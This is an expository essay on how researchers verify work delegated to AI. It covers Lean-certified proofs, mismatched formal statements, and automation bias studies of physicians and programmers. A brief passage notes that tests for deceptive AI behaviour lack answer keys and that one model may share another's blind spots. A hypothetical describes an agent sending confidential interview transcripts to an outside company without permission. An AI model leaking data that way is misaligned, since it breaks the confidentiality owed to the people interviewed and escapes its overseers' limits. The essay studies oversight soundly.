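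Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days. According to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, mathematicians can now use AI to check their own papers in the same way and need only a subscription to a leading model.

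Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. They confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis was right. It already stood in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts in number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiled. Dozens of people reported the same result.
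3. The code proved that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step was valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which showed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran it with Claude Code and published the scripts, so anyone can repeat the check without trusting the agent.

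Accepting the proof was not uncritical delegation, even though nobody had read its 17 million lines, because any of these checks could have shown it to be wrong. The case also conflicts with Zhang's claim that "verification requires the same expertise as production", because the checkers need no skill at finding proofs.

### What remains once the proof is correct

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural-looking version in Lean begins "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c*, *n*". But zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version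 is false.

This slip would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. By Xena's count, 290 of them had Lean code, but in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw the code beside the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

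The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because experts had already examined the statement. An AI system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem, in Lean, and the definitions needed to understand its statement take up around 5,600 lines. Xena reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all of the difficult definitions.

People also want to know why a theorem is true. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page working draft, written with the help of three AI systems, that explains the Riemann proof in more traditional terms. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking claims but proves none of them outright. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the new AI-assisted results in order of how "digested"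 they were, starting with a human-readable proof about fluid flow.

No checker can rank results by importance. Mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so they mainly hoped that a proof would contain ideas they could use elsewhere. Williams reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it does. At a research event described by Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, one speaker used the term "scientific taste" for the ability to tell an interesting result from one that is trivial, already understood or unlikely to lead anywhere. Current AI systems do not make this distinction reliably on their own.

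### Is a result that nobody understands complete?

Under Hilbert's definition, the Riemann proof is complete, because the definition does not require anyone to read it. Hales wrote six weeks before the announcement and did not discuss this case, but values mathematics most for its consistency and reliability "in support of science and civilization". By that standard, a certified proof is very valuable even before anyone can explain it. Many papers derive results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

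The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think a proof has to be something people can understand and share. Traditionally, a proof gives a mathematician reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted a proof of it is relying on testimony. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a similar point in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

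The objection is weaker as an argument about trust than as one about understanding. De Toffoli and Duede themselves note that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and most readers accept them on the word of authors and referees. Running an independent checker requires less trust, but it can require a lot of hardware. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and finished on a 96-core machine that Anthropic provided.

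The point about understanding is harder to answer. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Buzzard does not oppose the technology, and Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) describes its author as extremely excited about the future of mathematics, while many colleagues seem upset. McBurnett also reports a lecture in which Tao urged mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding its best proof.

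People can therefore use the theorem, but it needs more work before they can learn from it. This case also falls between uncritical delegation and augmentation. A researcher who has a certified proof but doesn't yet understand it has checked it, so the delegation was not uncritical. But augmentation requires being able to defend the result, and this researcher can defend the claim but not explain it.

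### Research on the safety of AI systems

Research on whether AI systems are safe has no checker like Lean. If a test for deceptive behaviour finds nothing, the model may be honest or the test may be too weak, and researchers often have no answer key to tell them which. The assistant may also resemble the system under study, so if one language model designs tests for another, both may have the blind spots that the tests should expose.

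*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied an easier version of the problem. It gave 416 online raters 3,957 questions that did have reliable answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Errors by Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60 with each other and 0.41 with human errors, so a second model was less likely than a person to notice what the first had missed. But people lost much of that advantage when they worked with AI help. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups of three raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% when they could see three candidate answers from Sonnet. The raters were not safety researchers, and the comparison doesn't establish that the help caused the drop, but it is still a reason for caution about using AI assistance to check AI-produced safety research.

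### What scientists say they would delegate

Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (published November 2026). Many would hand over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting experimental procedures and repetitive administration. They hoped to spend the time saved on fieldwork, mentoring or new ideas. Most of these tasks would count as execution in Zhang's scheme.

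Participants in an Ai2 study did not agree on which parts of a research project they would hand over to AI. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist refused to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness if reviewers used AI on other people's unpublished work. Ai2 drew the participants from an existing network and calls the study exploratory, so the study can't show how common these views are.

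Ai2 grouped the scientists' concerns into five dimensions of trust:

- **Validation:** whether researchers can check the work, including what the agent left out.
- **Privacy:** whether sensitive information stays protected.
- **Objectivity:** whether researchers can recognise bias, such as a search that returns only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.
- **Accountability:** who has to verify the findings and stand behind them.
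- **Transparency:** whether researchers can see how the agent reached its answer.

The rule about checking outputs does not fully cover these concerns. Suppose an agent sorts confidential interview transcripts by theme. The researcher can compare a sample with the originals, and a few mistakes might do little harm, so by that rule the task is a good one to delegate. But if the agent sends the transcripts to an outside company without permission, it breaches the confidentiality promised to the people interviewed, even if every label is correct. To prevent or detect such a breach, the researcher needs limits on what the agent can access and a record of what it did.

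Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that scientists cannot hand over any of their accountability. Because an agent can't be morally responsible for its contribution, the scientists who use it must oversee it, disclose what it did and answer questions about the work. These duties apply to a routine regression as much as to a new theory.

Which parts should be handed over can also depend on who is doing the research, even when the task and the available checks are the same. Some of the scientists Ai2 interviewed feared that relying on agents would reduce learning. EconoTimes gives the example of a familiar procedure that an experienced scientist might automate to save time, while a trainee might benefit from doing it unaided.

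## Do trained experts catch an AI system's mistakes?

A scientist who hands a familiar procedure to an AI agent may expect to notice its mistakes. Psychologists and medical researchers have tested this expectation mostly on doctors, by planting errors in advice that appears to come from an AI system. The doctors caught some errors but missed many, even when they were very experienced or had been trained in AI. It is less clear whether they were misled because the advice came from a machine. In other studies, experts ignored good advice.

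### Why supervising a machine is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem for people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because a computer controls it better than a person does, and then ask a person to watch the computer, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The computer works faster and weighs more factors, so the person can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. If the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear whose judgement should win when the two disagree.

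Bainbridge, citing studies of vigilance, writes that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop watching a system that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a researcher could tick "checked" beside forty references without taking in any of them.

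Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late to act. Language models often fail in ways that are hard to notice, such as fabricating a reference that has authors, a year and a journal, just like a real one.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute much of this to competition for attention. Complacency, or checking too little, appears when people handle several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one, because checking the machine leaves less time for the other tasks. They conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

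Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. Citing a paper the agent invented is an error of commission, and leaving a major study out of a review because the agent's search did not return it is an error of omission. A researcher can catch the invented paper by looking up every reference on the agent's list, but this check will not reveal the missing study. Errors of omission also occur in radiology. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which wrong prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers they had identified without it.

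People are more likely to make both kinds of error when a usually reliable system fails. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. They probably learn from experience to stop checking. If an agent gets one task in 100 seriously wrong, a researcher who carefully checks 50 tasks has a 61% chance of finding no serious mistakes (0.99⁵⁰), and may well decide that checking was a waste of time.

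A more reliable AI agent can leave more errors in the finished work if its user checks less carefully, unless the agent improves enough to make up for the lost checking. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong and its user misses a fifth of the errors, so 2% of tasks end up wrong. If a better agent gets 5% wrong but the user relaxes and misses three fifths of the errors, 3% end up wrong. With an agent that gets 1% wrong, only 0.9% end up wrong even if the user misses nine errors in ten.

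### A trial with AI-trained physicians

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI would still follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which they ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

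Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

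The main score covered more than the final diagnosis, so a participant who chose the wrong one could still earn points for sound reasoning. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians had to name three possible diagnoses for each case, list findings for and against each, choose the most likely one, and propose up to three next steps. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

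| | Error-free advice | Advice wrong in three cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis only | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The 14.0-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of 9.1 to 18.9. The preprint's interval was slightly wider, from 8.3 to 19.7. With either interval, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

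The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of what that difference would have been if the groups had been alike in the characteristics the model includes. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 people in each, one group can easily end up with somewhat stronger members. Here the adjusted gap is larger because the model, in effect, estimates that the physicians who got flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others if everyone had received the same advice. By this estimate, the raw gap understates the harm from the flawed advice by 2.4 points.

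Both gaps probably understate the harm from a wrong recommendation, because they average over all six cases and the advice was wrong in only three. If the planted errors did no harm in the other three cases, the adjusted gap in the three with wrong advice was about 28 points. If physicians who never consulted ChatGPT were also unaffected, the gap among those who did was about 40 points (28 ÷ 0.7). These estimates are rough, partly because a physician who noticed one planted error might have rejected a correct recommendation on the next case.

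### A bias towards machines, or the effect of wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the trial may show only the ordinary effect of wrong information. A misprint in a textbook would also lead some physicians to a wrong diagnosis, without showing a bias towards textbooks. The objection does not dispute the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. Warnings about AI should help if people trust machines too readily, but if they trust any plausible advice, they need to form their own view before taking advice from anyone. Warning cues seem to help somewhat. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they raised scores by 7.6 points among 72 physicians. But a cue that marks a particular answer as doubtful could help whichever explanation is right.

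The trial can't answer the objection because both of its groups had advice from ChatGPT. The gap between them therefore combines two effects:

gap = (score with error-free advice − score with no advice) + (score with no advice − score with flawed advice)

If the physicians would have scored 80% without advice, the error-free advice raised their scores by about 5 points and the flawed set of advice lowered them by about 7. If they would have scored only 73%, they did no worse overall with the flawed assistant than with none, and nearly all of the gap between the groups is the benefit of good advice. A third group with no advice would have shown which case is closer to the truth.

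To isolate a bias towards machines, a trial also needs a group that gets the same wrong advice from a person:

extra effect of the machine = score with wrong human advice − score with wrong machine advice

A positive result means people follow a machine's mistakes more readily than a person's. Zero means the source makes no difference, and a negative result means people are more suspicious of machines.

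Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, made this second comparison. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who read such images less often. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

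Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate, and whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human made no significant difference to accuracy. The radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as worse than the supposed human advice, yet they followed it just as much. Physicians were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so some had doubts they did not act on.

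| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Diagnosed both of those cases correctly | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Diagnosed all eight cases correctly | 13.0% | 3.9% |

The result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although a trial of this size could miss a small difference between the labels. The trial also had no group without advice, and some of the X-rays involved well-known pitfalls that would have led some physicians to misread them on their own.

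Other comparisons of human and machine advice have produced conflicting results. In a follow-up that used only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI system. *Source-Dependent Deference* calls the question unsettled, citing some studies in which people relied more on algorithms than on other people and others in which they forgave a machine's errors less easily than a person's.

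Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target in a hypothetical military scenario, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets gave a first answer, then received advice from an algorithm, advice from a human analyst or no advice, and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer after bad advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9% for the public, and rejecting correct advice was the more common error.

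These rates are far lower than those in the X-ray study. One likely reason is that everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. The difference between cadets and the public is harder to interpret. Cadets receive training in AI and high-stakes decisions, but they also differ from the public in many other ways, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that the training made the difference.

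In several studies with a no-advice baseline, experts did worse with wrong AI advice than with none. A trial by Jabbour and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased model. Their accuracy fell from about 73% without AI to 61.7% with the predictions alone and 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations, so the explanations barely helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar fall among 223 health professionals.

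*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a field experiment outside medicine, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants. On a task beyond the AI system's abilities, consultants who used it did 19 percentage points worse than those who did not. The system made the mistakes itself, so the harm does not depend on researchers planting errors.

Wrong advice from AI does damage, but there is little evidence that it does more damage than the same advice from a trusted colleague. The concern for researchers is therefore any confident answer they receive, from AI or a person, before they have worked out their own.

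### Following a label that the results contradict

In the trials described so far, physicians had to notice errors using only their own knowledge. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians evidence against the AI system as they worked. In two experiments, one with 105 physicians and one with 118, each participant imagined treating 60 patients who had a fictitious disease, one after another. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

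Patients in both categories responded identically, so the labels were irrelevant. The drug worked in the first experiment but not in the second. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each category from 0 to 100. The correct rating was how much the drug changed the chance of recovery.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
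| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The physicians treated the two categories differently throughout and came to believe that the drug worked better for patients with the favourable label. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

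A short calculation suggests why the mistake was hard to spot in the first experiment. Because the physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, more of those patients recovered:

- "highly sensitive": 0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% ≈ 65%
- "less sensitive": 0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 20% ≈ 48%

Anyone who looked only at which patients recovered would have concluded that the AI system was right, although the physicians' own choices had produced the difference between the two categories. To see the error, they had to compare only the patients who had received the drug, whose recovery rate was 70% in both categories.

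That can't explain the second experiment, where patients recovered equally often with or without treatment. To see this, the physicians needed to look at untreated patients, but on average they had left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Their ratings for this category were close to 70 in both experiments, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that percentage instead of the difference the drug made. This would explain the high ratings, but not the gap between the labels.

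Vinas and colleagues expected physicians with a better opinion of AI to follow the labels more closely, but found no such effect in the first experiment. They also didn't include a group whose labels came from a human classifier, so the results can't establish a bias towards machines. An earlier version of the experiments used ordinary internet users and didn't explicitly describe the classification as the work of an AI system. It produced much the same pattern, which suggests that there may not have been such a bias.

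The experiment was also much simpler than clinical practice. The physicians, who stated their profession in an online survey, saw only a label and an outcome, with no medical history. Nobody told them whether the system had been validated, and Vinas and colleagues think most of them probably assumed it had. Doctors also learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. People trained to test hypotheses might do better, and Vinas and colleagues suggest studying physicians with a background in clinical research.

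### Does experience help?

Experience seems to reduce the harm from wrong AI suggestions but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of this effect. The review reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

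Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the system suggested an incorrect answer. But Dratsch and colleagues had given them good reason to trust the system, and the study did not test a real product.

Other evidence is more favourable to experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where specialists did something close to their real jobs, which included all four that found none. The survey attributes this to online workers being paid to finish quickly and having little reason to review the advice properly. Lack of motivation could therefore explain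 part of the bias that experiments find, but thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, and the mammogram experiment shows that specialists can make serious mistakes in their own work.

A trial in real clinics also found no sign that doctors were copying an AI system. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists saw patients who had first talked to a chatbot. The researchers tried to tell those specialists' notes from those of doctors whose patients had not used it, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The chatbot did not noticeably change what the doctors did, but the trial did not test whether they would have caught its mistakes, because nobody planted any.

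### When experts rely on AI too little

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), more experienced pathologists relied less on AI suggestions, which makes them harder to mislead but may also lead them to reject correct ones. Kahn and colleagues give an extreme example of people rejecting a system's correct output, the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS *Vincennes*. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under severe stress, overrode it.

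*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 50 physicians, some of whom had access to a language model while the others used conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Those with access could have done a good deal better by using more of the model's output, although some may have received poor answers because they asked poor questions.

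The pattern may be general. In August 2026, Medical Economics reported on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* arguing that adding a physician tends to make results worse once AI is reliably better at a task. The essay cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI systems together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI system alone when the system was better.

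Simple arithmetic shows how a careful reviewer can have this effect:

right answers after review = right answers before + errors corrected − right answers overturned

Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 cases right. A reviewer corrects five of its ten errors but also overturns eight of its correct answers. That leaves 87 right answers, three fewer than without the review. The review would be worthwhile only if the errors it caught were more serious than the ones it introduced.

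Rejecting an AI system's answer on a hunch is no better than accepting it on one. A researcher who throws out an agent's regression because the result looks odd, without finding a fault in the data or the code, has not evaluated it. To show whether someone is a good judge of AI output, a trial has to count the correct answers they reject as well as the mistakes they catch.

### How far the findings carry over to research

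Researchers have some advantages over the doctors in these experiments. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had about 12 minutes per case, while a researcher can return to an analysis over several weeks. Time probably matters, since participants in *Stuck on Suggestions* relied more on the AI system when pressed for time. Researchers also put their names on the results, so they have more reason to check than an online worker does. They can also open the cited paper, rerun the code or ask a colleague.

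But time helps only if people spend it checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. In research, finding out that an agent has misread the results of a long paper may take an afternoon, while accepting its summary takes a second.

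Researchers also often know less about the work they delegate than the work they do themselves. A sociologist may ask an agent to apply a statistical method because the method is unfamiliar. That sociologist is more like the emergency and internal medicine physicians in the X-ray study, who were easier to mislead than the radiologists.

The self-confirming pattern in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues could easily recur in a literature review. Suppose an agent randomly sorts 60 papers into 30 "promising" and 30 "unpromising" ones. The researcher reads 27 of the first group and 17 of the second, and finds 70% of the papers they read in each group useful. That makes about 19 useful papers from the "promising" group and 12 from the other, so the sorting looks good even though it was worthless. To notice this, the researcher would have to compare the percentage of read papers that were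 useful in each group, and few people keep a record of that.

Errors of omission may be a bigger problem in research than in these trials, which mostly tested whether people follow a wrong answer. Siddique discusses a comparable task in safety engineering, where an engineer reviews an AI-generated list of ways a robot could hurt someone. Checking the listed items is a limited job with visible progress, while looking for missing dangers has no clear end. Siddique assumes, without having measured it, that engineers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on the items already listed. An engineer who does think of a missing danger may also drop it, believing the AI system would have included it if it mattered.

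The greatest difference from ordinary research is that Qazi and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so they knew how many there were. A researcher who finds three mistakes in an agent's analysis does not know whether it contained three or ten, and this problem extends well beyond research on AI safety. People also cannot simply sense when they have been misled. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students became more accurate with a chatbot's help, but they could not tell when its influence had helped them and when it had done harm.

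## Why do people miss errors in work an agent has finished?

Most of the doctors in those trials judged one piece of advice at a time, such as a suggested diagnosis for a single X-ray. Someone who delegates research to an agent usually gets a finished product, perhaps a cleaned dataset with an analysis and a page of results. The agent may have made hundreds of small decisions, and the user has to work out which ones to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) contrasts accepting a single suggested function with judging changes from an agent that has edited several files, run commands and revised its plan. Researchers have rarely tested whether what they know about reviewing suggestions also applies to such agents, though they often assume it does.

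### What a finished product hides

People can miss errors in finished work because it looks complete, whereas they tend to ask questions when they see gaps in a half-finished analysis. Suppose an agent merges two surveys and drops every respondent whose postcode has an unusual format. The results table still has all its columns, so a reader may not notice that a tenth of the sample is missing.

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 regular users of AI agents review completed runs that contained errors. Participants detected more errors when they could see a diagram of the agent's steps than when they had only the prompt. Some errors were difficult or impossible to identify from the final output. Participants found errors mainly when they compared several kinds of evidence.

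A passed test can also seem to settle the matter. How much it really establishes depends on how many errors the test would catch. If correct work always passes, then:

chance of an error after a pass = *e* × *s* / (*e* × *s* + 1 − *e*)

Here *e* is the share of outputs that contain an error, and *s* is the share of those errors that pass the test. If 10% of outputs contain an error and half of those errors pass, an output that passes has about a 5% chance of containing an error. If 90% of the errors pass, the chance is still about 9%.

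According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), tests stop being independent evidence that the code works once AI writes both the code and the tests. If an agent misreads a requirement, it may well write a test based on the same misreading, and the faulty code will pass.

Asking an agent to check its own work has similar limits. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that work through a computer's command line checked their complete solutions 99.5% of the time. When a check pointed to an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But the agents missed many errors and fixed only about half of those they found.

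### An experiment with planted defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an agent's finished code and recorded how people checked it. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or adding up members' bills. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could then read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent.

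Participants had to get the code to pass a set of automatic checks before handing in a task. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it contained a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks, and a comment described the error to the participant. The order of the conditions varied between participants. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before completing the last three tasks.

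Participants easily found the errors that the checks exposed, but they resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Half of the agent's code that passed the checks at the start was defective, so passing was poor evidence that the code worked. The experiment therefore differs from everyday use of a reliable agent, where a person who expects the code to work is usually right.

Participants who rated their Python skill higher resolved a larger share of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7% (2 of 12), intermediate programmers 39.1%, and advanced programmers 57.1% (8 of 14), though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at catching errors than those who seldom did, which suggests that knowing the subject matters more than being used to the tool.

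### Feeling careful, looking careful and catching the error

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight, which can easily come apart:

| Kind of oversight | What it means | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 |
| Behavioural | What people visibly do to evaluate it | Reading code, rereading requirements, running tests, questioning the agent |
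| Effective | Whether the evaluation finds and fixes the error | Defect resolved or not |

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for missed ones. Participants then saw their results, but in the second round they were still nearly as confident when they missed a defect (3.94) as when they resolved one (4.22).

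Thoroughness ratings were more useful, though only for comparing tasks done by the same person. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. Comparing different people's ratings was much less informative, because those who gave higher ratings had not necessarily checked more.

A researcher who notices that they checked a piece of work less than usual may therefore have a useful warning, but a supervisor would learn little by comparing two students' ratings. Even the researcher's warning is uncertain, because participants gave their ratings after each task and finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

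Smart glasses and a watch recorded participants' eye movements, heart activity and breathing. None of these measures reliably showed whether someone was about to miss a defect.

### Where the checking broke down

The billing task shows why an active user can still miss an error. The program had to calculate each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancellations. It should have subtracted refunds and excluded cancelled charges, but the agent's code did neither. For a member with a $50 approved charge and a $50 refund, it would return $50 instead of zero.

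To find this defect, the participant had to test a refund or notice the mistake while reading the code. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it. A test with a cancelled charge would pass, because the code handles cancellations correctly.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks. The 43 misses occurred at different stages:

| Where the checking broke down | Missed defects |
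|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it successfully | 4 |

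Participants had evidence of the defect in front of them in only nine of the misses. Most had been active but had not asked what could go wrong in this particular task.

In the five cases where participants tested the wrong risk, they were not delegating uncritically, because their tests could have exposed other errors in the code. But their oversight was still ineffective because they missed the actual error, as even a careful researcher can.

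Participants resolved 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They made additional checks in just over 91% of cases in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 54.3% of cases in the second, up from 30.6%. The quality of their checking therefore seems to have improved more than the amount.

Practice may explain part of this improvement, and so may the results participants saw between rounds. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Researchers seldom get feedback this quickly, because an error in an analysis can go unnoticed for years.

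### When checking or correcting takes effort

A targeted check takes longer than a generic one because the user has to reread the requirements, imagine a failure and work out the right answer. In interviews before the programming experiment, 12 regular AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when they were short of time or when little was at stake. One participant in the experiment also said the tasks "felt low stakes". Some participants may therefore have missed errors because they reasonably decided to save effort.

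Skipping a check can be reasonable for the researcher and still bad for everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a piece of work has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, and a 20-minute check would catch 80% of such errors. If a missed error wastes 40 hours in total, the check saves an average of 1.6 hours (0.05 × 0.8 × 40). But if only two of those 40 hours fall on the researcher and the rest on readers, the check saves the researcher less than five minutes on average. A researcher who considered only their own time would skip it, even though it saves much more time overall than it takes.

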